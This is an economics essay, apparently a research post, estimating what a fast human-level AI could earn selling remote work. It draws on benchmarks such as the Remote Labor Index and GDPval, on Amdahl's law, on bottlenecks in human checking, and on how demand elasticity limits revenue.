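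Many results are also hard to credit to one adviser. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos contrast AI fraud detection, whose accuracy the client can check, with strategy advice, whose effects mix with those of everything else the company does. More data can show that profits rose, but not that the advice caused the rise. For such work, they expect contracts with a base fee plus a bonus to be the lasting arrangement. The consultancy McKinsey disclosed in November 2025 that about a quarter of its global fees came from outcome-based pricing.

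An owner with a fast AI could sign hundreds of such contracts at once, so that good and bad results averaged out. They would average out less if the copies shared a flaw, because the copies could all make the same mistake for different clients in the same month.

### How much work can anyone do remotely?

Consulting is a small part of the work an AI could sell. The broader market is remote work, which a person can do entirely with a computer and an internet connection. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs account for about 46% of US wages. This implies that they pay about 45% more than other jobs on average.

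Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, got a similar figure, 34%, but his is a share of tasks, not jobs. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, as remote or not, and checked a small random sample by hand. The remote tasks are scattered across many occupations. Only 13% of occupations had all of their top five tasks labeled remote, and only 18% had all of their top three.

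The methods explain part of this gap. Dingel and Neiman ruled out jobs using survey answers about working conditions, for example if most workers were outdoors every day or the average worker used email less than once a month. A job could pass that test and still include tasks that people normally do face to face. Barnett also points to the earlier study's purpose, which was to find out who could work from home during the 2020 pandemic, when people accepted remote versions of services they usually want in person, such as doctor's appointments.

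Dingel and Neiman's figure is closer to an upper limit on the jobs an AI could take over whole. Barnett's task count suggests that many of those jobs would have to be split up first, leaving a person to do the tasks the AI can't. But the count also includes remote tasks within jobs that can't be done from home, such as a site manager's paperwork, and an AI's owner could sell that work too.

One AI startup estimates that all US workers together earn around $18 trillion a year, which is probably high. 46% of that is $8.3 trillion. Barnett's 34% would be $6.1 trillion if remote tasks paid the same as other tasks. Either way, an AI earning $87.6 million would have about a thousandth of 1% of the market.

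### When the owner stops being a price-taker

One AI is clearly too small to affect wages in general, but an owner with enough copies is not. There is no sharp line, so suppose a seller can add 1% to a market before its sales noticeably move the price. This illustration shows how many AIs that would take, if each sold every hour:

| Market | At human speed | At 10 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
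| Hours billed by two consulting firms (7.4 million a year) | 8 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| US pay in jobs people can do from home ($8.3 trillion, at $100 an hour) | 95,000 | 9,500 | 950 |
| Hours of the world's knowledge workers (2 trillion a year) | 2.3 million | 230,000 | 23,000 |

The first row combines the three FTI Consulting divisions with Charles River Associates. The market for such advice is larger than these two firms, but even if it were ten times their combined size, one AI at a hundred times human speed would add over 1% to the supply. The estimate of several hundred million dollars a year from consulting assumes that the AI doesn't affect prices, so it fails even for a single AI. The estimate at $100 an hour holds for many more AIs, provided the owner spreads the work over many occupations, since a thousand fast AIs all preparing tax returns would soon affect the price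 of that work.

The third row starts from roughly 1 billion knowledge workers, the count in Milkweed's *Compute as People*, each working 2,000 hours a year. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI in 2025 is 7 million digital workers, each doing eight hours of work every day. That comes to about 20 billion hours a year, or 1% of the knowledge workers' total, though the models couldn't do most of the work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million leading-model agents at once. Working at human speed around the clock, they would supply 14 to 75% of the hours that knowledge workers put in.

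The owner of one fast AI can reasonably use today's wages to estimate its earnings, but a leading AI company can't. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* treats releasing such AIs at large scale as a huge increase in the labor supply, which pushes wages down unless capital or technology grows to match.

### Estimates by other writers

Writers who discuss fast AIs usually count years of work without estimating what that work would earn. A forum post, *How much is 1.8 million years of work*, translates Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 into the labor of around 40 million people over 2.4 months. At $100 an hour, that work would be worth about $1.6 trillion, or $7.9 trillion over a full year. The yearly figure is nearly all the pay in US jobs that people can do from home. Even if the forecast of hours is fair, one developer couldn't sell that much work at $100 an hour.

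AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about very rapid AI progress, gives more extreme numbers. It projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed with only 6% of its computing power. In a year, they would do the equivalent of 438 billion hours of human work, worth $43.8 trillion at $100 an hour. That is over twice the startup's figure for all US pay. The scenario's copies are superintelligent and do AI research for their own company, so the company would not be selling those hours.

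Milkweed comes closer to a usable figure by working from chips. He estimates that half an hour on an H100 equals an hour of expert human labor, for tasks that models can already do. One chip could then supply 17,520 human-hour equivalents a year, worth $1.75 million at $100 each. Renting that chip at Erdil's price of $2 an hour would cost only $17,520 a year. If selling professional work earned a hundred times the rent, renters would bid the rent up until most of the gap closed. The gap suggests that buyers pay far less than $100 for the hours current models can supply, or that most of those hours go unsold.

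Milkweed concluded that AI labor was still small, because all the chips installed by the end of 2024 could supply only 8 million hours of work per hour, against 1 billion knowledge workers. This comparison understates AI labor because chips can run all night. Over a year, they could have supplied about 3.5% of the knowledge workers' hours.

BlueDot Impact's *Why are people building AI systems* suggests that AI companies could capture almost half of current wages in developed countries. It also suggests that employers might hire an AI software engineer for the minimum wage, which they could never do with an experienced human. These two outcomes are hard to reconcile, because an AI working at human speed for the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour would earn at most $63,510 a year. To collect what human engineers earn now, its maker would have to sell many times more hours than they work.

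Brain emulations, the subject of Hanson's essay, do much worse on this calculation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates that running one emulation at up to about five times human speed would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At that top speed, its owner would have to charge $4,000 to $16,000 for each hour's worth of human work to cover the computing. At Shulman's rate of $100, the owner would take in $500 an hour and lose at least $19,500 an hour.

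## How well does AI do paid remote work today?

An AI's owner can charge human rates only for work that clients accept. Since 2025, researchers have tested AI systems on jobs with known prices. They took the jobs from freelance platforms or modeled them on the work of experienced professionals. No client paid the AI in any of these tests, and any "earnings" reported are the sum of what people charged for the jobs the AI completed.

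### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) comes closest to the business of selling remote work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding a few from elsewhere, they had 240 projects, including product animations, floor plans and music arrangements. Each project comes with a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work.

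The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633, or about $22 an hour. Some of these prices are several years old, but the rate is still far below the $100 an hour in Shulman's example. At $22 an hour, an AI that worked at human speed and sold every hour of the year would earn about $192,000 instead of $876,000.

Three people compare each AI's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best system was Manus, an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to do multi-step jobs by itself). Its work was accepted on six projects, or 2.5%. Freelancers had charged $1,720 for those six and $143,991 for the whole set, so Manus would have earned 1.2% of the money.

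Many of the failures were basic. About 36% of the AI systems' deliverables were incomplete, and about 18% had corrupt, empty or unusable files. Failures included a video that ran for 8 seconds when the brief asked for 8 minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and collecting data from websites.

Scores had risen a good deal by July 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Early reports such as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) gave Fable 5 16.1%, a figure based on the 218 projects tested before US export controls interrupted the work. These scores predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current systems can probably do more.

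Some of the improvement came from giving the systems more resources. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the first systems had one hour per project, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* puts their budget at $30. The July systems had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticized each draft as a demanding client would. But Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with more time and software than the first systems, so the models must have improved too.

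The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months to see results. Consultants spend much of the day talking to clients and working in teams, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an AI could do the whole job.

### Professional deliverables

GDPval, a test from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers more ordinary office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work. The tasks come from 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. One task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, and another is to write up an insurance investigation.

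The 220 tasks that the researchers graded took a professional 6.7 hours on average. The researchers multiplied the hours by the median wage in each occupation to estimate an average labor cost of $361 per task. The Remote Labor Index instead uses prices that freelancers reported.

Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons, and GPT-5 won or tied 39%. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for that model.

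Newer models do not always do better at this kind of work. On its own version of GDPval, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra tied for first place in the tester's general index. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and a 45-point gap means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol. Astra also took about half as many steps per office task as Sol.

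When experts looked again at the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, roughly one task in 50 went catastrophically wrong. For a firm that is liable for its advice, a few such mistakes could cost more than the AI saved.

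### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval tasks but succeeded on only 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. GPT-5 scored 39% and 1.7%. Since each model took both tests, the gap between its two scores must come mainly from the tests.

Much of the difference between results on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval comes from the type of work. The Remote Labor Index uses projects whose results graders can see or hear, so it contains a lot of animation, 3D modeling, design and music. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and its deliverables are typically documents, spreadsheets and slides. Current models are much better at text than at shapes and sounds. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was crude and had no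 surface textures.

The tests also require different amounts of work. A Remote Labor Index project is a whole commission, including every file the client ordered. A GDPval task is a self-contained piece of someone's job, with instructions on what to do and where to find the data. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context, something employees in most offices have to do every day.

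A third test, APEX-Agents, restores some of the mess of real work by making the AI find what it needs among irrelevant files. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. People need only about two hours per task, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%, by Opus 4.6. The tasks are deliberately hard for AI, so 30% probably understates what a consultancy could get from the model. Still, the result is a good reason not to apply GDPval scores to consulting.

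An AI's owner choosing which jobs to accept would learn more from the type of work than from its length. Models do worse on longer GDPval tasks, but their success rate on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer. They still can't transcribe a short piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours.

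The grading rules also differ. Graders for the Remote Labor Index judge whether a client would accept the work, while experts for GDPval choose which of two pieces they prefer. Preference can be the harder standard, since acceptable work often loses to something better, but it can be easier if graders favor a polished appearance. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how closely graders in either test think like paying customers. The differences in grading partly offset each other and are unlikely to account for a gap of almost 80 percentage points.

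Brand and Burnham expect that even AI that scores very high on these tests would change how professionals work rather than replace them. People would spend less time producing documents and designs, and more time planning, delegating and checking.

### Software jobs

AI does best on paid work in software. *SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on more than 1,400 Upwork jobs that paid $1 million in total, from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features. For a coding job, the AI writes the code, and automated tests check whether the finished program works. Experienced engineers verified each test three times. For a management job, the AI chooses between proposals for doing the work and gets credit if it picks the one the original manager chose.

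The best model in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 26.2% of the coding jobs and 44.9% of the management jobs. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of such tests, that would have earned it about $403,000. LLM Stats' *SWE-Lancer (IC-Diamond subset)* lists GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model from 2026, at 81.4% on a public subset of the coding jobs. It also lists the older GPT-5 at 100%, which is hard to believe because its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 74.6%.

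Even 81.4% may be too high an estimate of how well AI does paid work. OpenAI published these jobs in 2025, so later models may have seen them in training. A program can also pass every test and still be hard for the client's engineers to maintain. But automated tests help anyone selling AI work, because the client can easily check whether the job is done.

### Do clients already choose AI over people?

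In a survey of 1,106 employed US adults, one in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, published in August 2026, reports the results, which cover ten common work tasks. The polling firm Ipsos (2026) ran the survey in July with a nationally representative sample.

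This is direct evidence that AI is replacing some paid help, but it doesn't show how much money is involved. One of the ten tasks might take 20 minutes a week. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) suggests that the time saved is often small. About 55% of US workers had used AI on the job. Among those who had used it in the past week, a quarter said it had saved them less than an hour, and another 31% said one to two hours.

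The effect on freelancers has been sharper. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article about freelance platforms on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Upwork's managers told investors AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. That range includes the median project in the Remote Labor Index. The data firm Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 main categories, including 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. AI may not be the only reason for such a broad decline.

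A study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang found a smaller drop. It followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026, and SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI. In those categories, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became about 8% less useful for predicting who would be hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. An AI with no track record therefore has a better chance of winning work, but its owner has to compete on price.

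Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, reports in Masters of Scale's *What the jobs report isn't telling you about AI* that 23% of businesses that moved work to AI are already bringing people back. Upwork makes money when businesses hire freelancers, so the figure may be biased, but it is consistent with AI's high failure rates on the Remote Labor Index.

Prices have also fallen for AI-assisted work. Huxiu reports that Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the year to early 2026, while average income per contract fell 13%. Demand for this work is growing, but so is the number of people who can supply it. Upwork (2026), the company's survey of skilled US knowledge workers, found that 38% now freelance, up from 28% a year earlier.

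### What the AI's work is worth to a client

Where AI can do a job, it costs far less than a person. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5's computing cost about 76 cents for a task that took $361 of an expert's time, or 474 times less. But an expert also had to check the result, which took 109 minutes and cost $86 on average. If the work isn't good enough, a person has to do it again.

For a client who tries the AI once and pays a person to redo any failures, the expected cost of a task is

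cost = P + R + (1 − w) × H

Here *P* is the price of the AI's work, *R* is the cost of reviewing it, *w* is the share of tasks on which the AI matches or beats a professional, and *H* is the cost of having a person do the task. For GPT-5, the client's expected cost is about $307, a saving of only 15% over having a person do the task.

The same formula gives the most that a client would pay. Using the AI is worthwhile only if the total is below *H*, so *P* has to be less than *w* × *H* − *R*. As an illustration, these are the limits for three levels of ability, assuming that review always costs $86:

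| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | An AI that never loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks won or tied | 39% | 84.9% | 100% |
| Expected cost of redoing failures | $220 | $55 | $0 |
| Most a client would pay per task | $55 | $220 | $275 |
| Most a client would pay per human-hour equivalent | $8 | $33 | $41 |

The professionals in this calculation cost $54 an hour. GPT-5.5's work is worth at most 61% of that. Even an AI that never loses is worth only 76% as long as clients check everything it does. If the 61% also held for work at Shulman's $100 an hour, his figure of $876,000 a year would fall to about $535,000.

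These limits are a little too low. A supervisor often reviews a person's work too, and if that takes as long as reviewing the AI's, the cost of review cancels out and GPT-5.5's limit rises to $306. Clients would also keep some of the AI's work that loses a comparison. But the calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which would lower the limits.

Failure raises costs even more on the Remote Labor Index. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project and passed on 15.8% of them, each accepted project would cost $949, compared with $633 for a freelancer. Opus 4.8, with its $50 budget, would cost $600. Actual spending was lower because many attempts ended before reaching the limit. To match a freelancer's price, Fable 5 would have to spend no more than about $100 per attempt, assuming that the projects it completes are of average value.

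The owner could save money by accepting only the kinds of jobs the AI does well, but can't yet rely on another AI to catch the failures. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge approved 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while human judges approved 8.3%, so people would have rejected at least half of the work the automated judge approved.

Mazeika and colleagues measure the effect on prices with "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of all the projects falls if a client always uses the cheapest method that produces acceptable work. Suppose three projects cost $200, $600 and $1,200 from freelancers, and an AI can do only the smallest, for $20. The total falls from $2,000 to $1,820, so autoflation is 9%, even though the price of the smallest project falls by 90%.

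An estimate based on human wages would fit only the two larger projects, since the client can already buy the smallest for $20. GPT-5's users similarly paid about 76 cents for work that could have been worth up to $55 to them. On the Remote Labor Index, the best AI tested by July 2026 still failed on more than 80% of projects. A new human-level AI that could do them would compete with freelancers who charge about $22 an hour.

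## How much of its speed turns into finished work?

A fast AI can shorten only the parts of a project that it does itself. Suppose a person needs 50 working days to write a report on a factory, and spends 10 of them waiting for the accounts, a site inspection and the client's answers. An AI that works 100 times as fast does the other 40 days of work in 0.4 days but still waits 10 days. It finishes in 10.4 days, only about 4.8 times as fast as the person.

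The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who used this reasoning in 1967 to show how little extra processors can speed up some programs. If *w* is the share of the project's original duration that the AI can't shorten, and *s* is its speed multiple, then

how many times sooner it finishes = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

As *s* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the result approaches 1/*w*. These are the results for several shares of waiting:

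| Share of the project spent waiting | At 10 times human speed | At 100 times | At unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

An AI working at 10 times human speed would deliver the factory report on day 14. At 100 times human speed, it would deliver the report less than four days earlier.

### What the AI has to wait for

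Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five factors that limit what extra intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, problems too chaotic to predict, constraints from people (such as laws and habits), and the laws of physics. Cells take time to grow, for example, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next. Amodei has a cleverer AI in mind. For one that is only faster, the speed of the outside world and the constraints from people matter most, because they make it wait.

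Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals, or by improving how clinical trials work. On a smaller scale, an AI writing a factory report could shorten its wait by sending the client all its questions on the first day. If that cut the waiting from 10 days to 5, the AI would finish in 5.4 days, 9.3 times as fast as a person. Amdahl's law treats *w* as fixed, but lowering it can be worth far more than buying a faster AI.

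### Taking on other projects

Amdahl's law limits how soon the AI can finish one project, but not how many it can finish in a year. While it writes the factory report, the AI is idle 96% of the time. With 26 such reports under way at once, it could fill the gaps and finish an average of 2.5 a day. A person who also filled every gap would finish one every 40 days, so the AI would produce the full 100 times as much. An owner with enough orders therefore loses almost no output to waiting.

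Some developers already run several AI agents at once. METR found that its measurements of how long these developers spend on a task are unreliable, according to Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

Switching between projects works well when the waits are independent of each other. For example, taking on another legal case doesn't delay the court dates of the others. But if one partner at a consultancy has to approve every report, and each approval takes a day, the AI can finish only one report a day even if it could write 2.5 a day, and more orders would only make the partner's queue longer.

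### What is finishing sooner worth?

A fast AI can earn more than an equivalent set of slower copies only if someone will pay to have a job finished sooner. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *The Value of AI's Speed Is Underrated* that businesses focus too much on AI's low cost and too little on its speed. He gives the example of a lender that approves loans in minutes instead of days. It could attract borrowers who need money quickly, and lend its capital sooner. A company that answers requests for proposals faster might also win more contracts.

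Many of these benefits don't require an AI that runs much faster than people. A loan application that takes days probably spends most of that time in a queue. If the review itself takes an hour, an AI working at human speed will finish in an hour if it starts immediately. The lender could get most of the benefit by running enough copies to start each review right away.

The simplest way to charge for speed is a rush fee, which AI companies charge for the fast modes described earlier. Suppose the client for the factory report would pay $1,000 for each day saved. An AI at 10 times human speed saves 36 days, worth $36,000. At 100 times human speed it saves 39.6 days, so the second tenfold increase adds only $3,600.

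Finishing sooner can also bring in revenue earlier, but the value of this depends on whether the early start adds sales or only makes the same sales happen earlier. If a program earns $100,000 a month until a rival replaces it on a fixed date, launching it 10 months sooner brings in another $1 million. If launching sooner only makes $1 million of revenue arrive 10 months earlier, the gain is about $83,000 at an annual discount rate of 10%.

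Ng also points out that a team able to test 20 ideas a month can explore in a way that a team testing one can't. If each idea has a 5% chance of working, 20 tests give a 64% chance of at least one success. But 20 copies of a slower AI could run those tests at the same time. A fast AI does better than copies when each result shapes the next test, but then it has to wait for each result. If a person takes four weeks to build a version of a product and customers need a week to try it, the person gets through about 10 rounds a year. An AI working at 100 times human speed gets through 50.

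Speed could be worth most when companies compete to finish first. If the first company to submit a working design gets the whole contract, finishing a day ahead of a rival could be worth as much as finishing a year ahead. Once every bidder has a similar AI, that advantage disappears and most of the benefit goes to the client. Ng gives no figures for how much extra revenue speed brings in, so an earnings estimate that includes a premium for speed has to base it on particular jobs with deadlines or rivals.

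### Slow corporations

Running an AI faster and running more copies of it differ most in large research projects, because so much of the work depends on earlier results. Greenblatt and Lifland use their imaginary companies to estimate how much faster AI research would go if AI did all of it.

NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, with 4,000 researchers and a year to work. SlowCorp has the same total computing power, but only one week and 800 researchers, none of them better than NormalCorp's median. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. AutomatedCorp has 50 years of working time and 200,000 researchers, all world-class. They argue that if SlowCorp would be badly handicapped, AutomatedCorp should have a similarly large advantage over NormalCorp. They put AutomatedCorp's speedup at 10 times or more, with a best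 guess of about 20.

The argument assumes that human speed isn't special. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. To them, speeding up to our level would look the way speeding up to AutomatedCorp's level looks to us. Unless there is some independent reason to think research is near its limits at human speed, we should expect gains similar to those the aliens would get from reaching our speed.

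One possible reason is that AI companies have already balanced their spending on researchers and computing. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the usual water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. They doubt the comparison because the computing used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years without becoming useless. Their objection is incomplete, because researchers may learn most from experiments close in size to the largest current models, and the number of those that a company can afford has grown much less.

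There is also disagreement about how much a project loses when it uses many workers instead of a few fast ones. Economists often assume that *n* people working on a shared problem do as much as *n*^λ people working without any loss, where λ is between 0 and 1. Greenblatt and Lifland use 0.7 for the step from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000. As an illustration, this is how many human-speed copies it would take to match one AI at 100 times human speed:

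| λ | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (no loss) | 100 |
| 0.7 | 720 |
| 0.3 | 4.6 million |

The loss could be severe if separate groups kept making the same discoveries, or if managing the groups took more and more of their time. AI copies might coordinate better than people, since they can share what they know more directly. Nobody has measured λ for a large team of human-level AIs, and the table shows how much the results depend on it. For unrelated jobs, λ is close to 1 and the choice hardly matters.

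Even the guess of 20 is well below AutomatedCorp's 50-fold advantage in speed, although the company also has 50 times as many researchers and better ones. Under Amdahl's law, doing the work 50 times faster would also make a project 20 times faster overall if only 3% of its original time was spent waiting.

### Checking as a bottleneck

Human checking may be the most important delay for an AI that sells professional work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this checking will become the scarce input as AI work gets cheaper. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, but checking the result still takes human time and experience, so the gap between what AI can do and what people can check widens.

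They use this to explain which AI products sold first. A user can judge a chatbot's answer, an image or a few lines of code in seconds. Checking a year-long business plan is much harder, because the mistakes may not show until the plan has failed.

In GDPval, the OpenAI test described earlier, experts took an average of 109 minutes to check work that takes a professional 6.7 hours. At that rate, an AI running all year at 100 times human speed would need about 120 full-time checkers. At the experts' pay in that test, they would cost about $11 million a year, while the AI would bring in $87.6 million at $100 an hour. The owner of one such AI could afford this, but a company running a thousand of them would have to find 120,000 qualified people.

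Clients might check less as they came to trust the AI. Few people check everything a good accountant does, and if experts checked one job in ten, the AI would need 12 checkers instead of 120. Catalini and colleagues warn that competition could push companies to use work that nobody has properly checked. They also warn against relying on AI to check AI, since both may miss the same errors. The Remote Labor Index's automated judge approved more than twice as many of one model's projects as human judges did, which is a reason to take this warning seriously.

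Their model also predicts that fewer people will eventually become expert checkers if AI takes over junior jobs, because people learn to judge professional work by doing its routine parts. Whoever can guarantee a result and pay for mistakes could then earn more than whoever supplies the work. The AI's owner could offer the guarantee, but would have to know how often the AI fails.

### From code to released software

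Software is the best place to test these ideas, because programmers leave detailed records. They save a set of changes to a program as a commit, ask colleagues to review and accept changes through a pull request, and publish a finished version as a release.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer's activity before and after adopting an AI tool, and matched each one with a similar developer who had been active on the same date a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, to agents that work on their own. Together they had these effects:

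| Output per developer | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The 17-fold increase in lines of code exaggerates the gain in useful code because AI can be wordy, so commits are a better measure. Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. By Amdahl's law, releases would rise by that much if about 64% of the effort behind them got no faster and the rest became 2.8 times as fast, matching the rise in commits.

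Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other, and at zero they can't replace each other at all. From the autocomplete results, they estimate that σ is about 0.25. They also estimate that a 1% rise in output at one stage initially raises output at the next by about 0.75%, a figure they call θ. If human effort stays the same, even unlimited output at one stage can multiply output at the next by no more than

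(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)) = 0.25^(−1/3) ≈ 1.59

When applied to all five steps from lines of code to releases, the model predicts that an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by about 9%. Autocomplete actually raised them by 10%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised them by 20%, probably because they also help with later stages. A human-level AI could help with every stage, so today's gap between commits and releases is a poor guide to what it would achieve, though people would still have to want the software.

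The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not grow. The share with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or users haven't found them. They also couldn't measure software that companies build for their own use, where the gains may be larger.

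*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one such setting, a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double pull requests per engineer within a year. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. When developers were compared with one another in the same month, AI adoption and use accounted for about a 1.5-fold increase. That comparison misses improvements that reached everyone at once, such as AI reviewers, so the true effect of AI could be anywhere between the two figures.

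Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from 19% to about 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with written comments from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Catalini and colleagues would expect this decline in human review, although it hasn't yet caused visible harm. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, but that measure misses bugs that no one has found and code that will be hard to maintain later.

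The company had many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry. The heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, and gains were small in older code.

Other studies have found the same bottleneck at more companies. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms and found that AI agents made coding more productive, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so the gains didn't fully reach the firms' output. A November update covers 720,542 engineers (Woodruff 2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*). AI reviewers also give developers something else to check. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check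 whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid.

### Speed and value

Even finished work may be worth less than the time a person would have needed to do it. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased their speed and, separately, the value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times. The medians for three different questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

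METR had expected a gap because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week. That is a large gain in speed, but the dashboard may not have been worth a week of work.

Both numbers could be too high. In METR's experiment in early 2025, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. The later survey also didn't use a random sample. METR found most participants through its own contacts, GitHub, academic directories and X, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

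Experiments, by contrast, now probably underestimate the gain from AI. METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of developers in its newer trial were keeping some tasks out of it because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most.

If someone gets through three times as much work and creates 1.4 to 2 times as much value, the average piece of work is worth 47% to 67% of what it was before. An AI's owner who sold all its hours to one client could see a similar fall, because the client would run out of important jobs and move on to less valuable ones. An owner with many clients could have the AI do each client's most valuable work first.

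## What happens to its earnings as more such AIs are run?

A client eventually runs out of important jobs, and so does a whole market if enough AIs work in it. After that, clients buy more hours only if the price drops, so an owner can't keep earning today's wage for every extra hour. How far the price drops depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%.

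If the elasticity *e* is the same at every price, the price of an hour is proportional to Q^(−1/e), where *Q* is the number of hours sold. Revenue is price times quantity, so

total revenue ∝ Q × Q^(−1/e) = Q^(1 − 1/e)

Suppose an hour of some kind of work costs $100 today, and AIs raise the supply to 100 times what people provide:

| Elasticity of demand | New price per hour | Total revenue compared with today |
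|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 cent | One hundredth |
| 1 | $1 | The same |
| 2 | $10 | 10 times |

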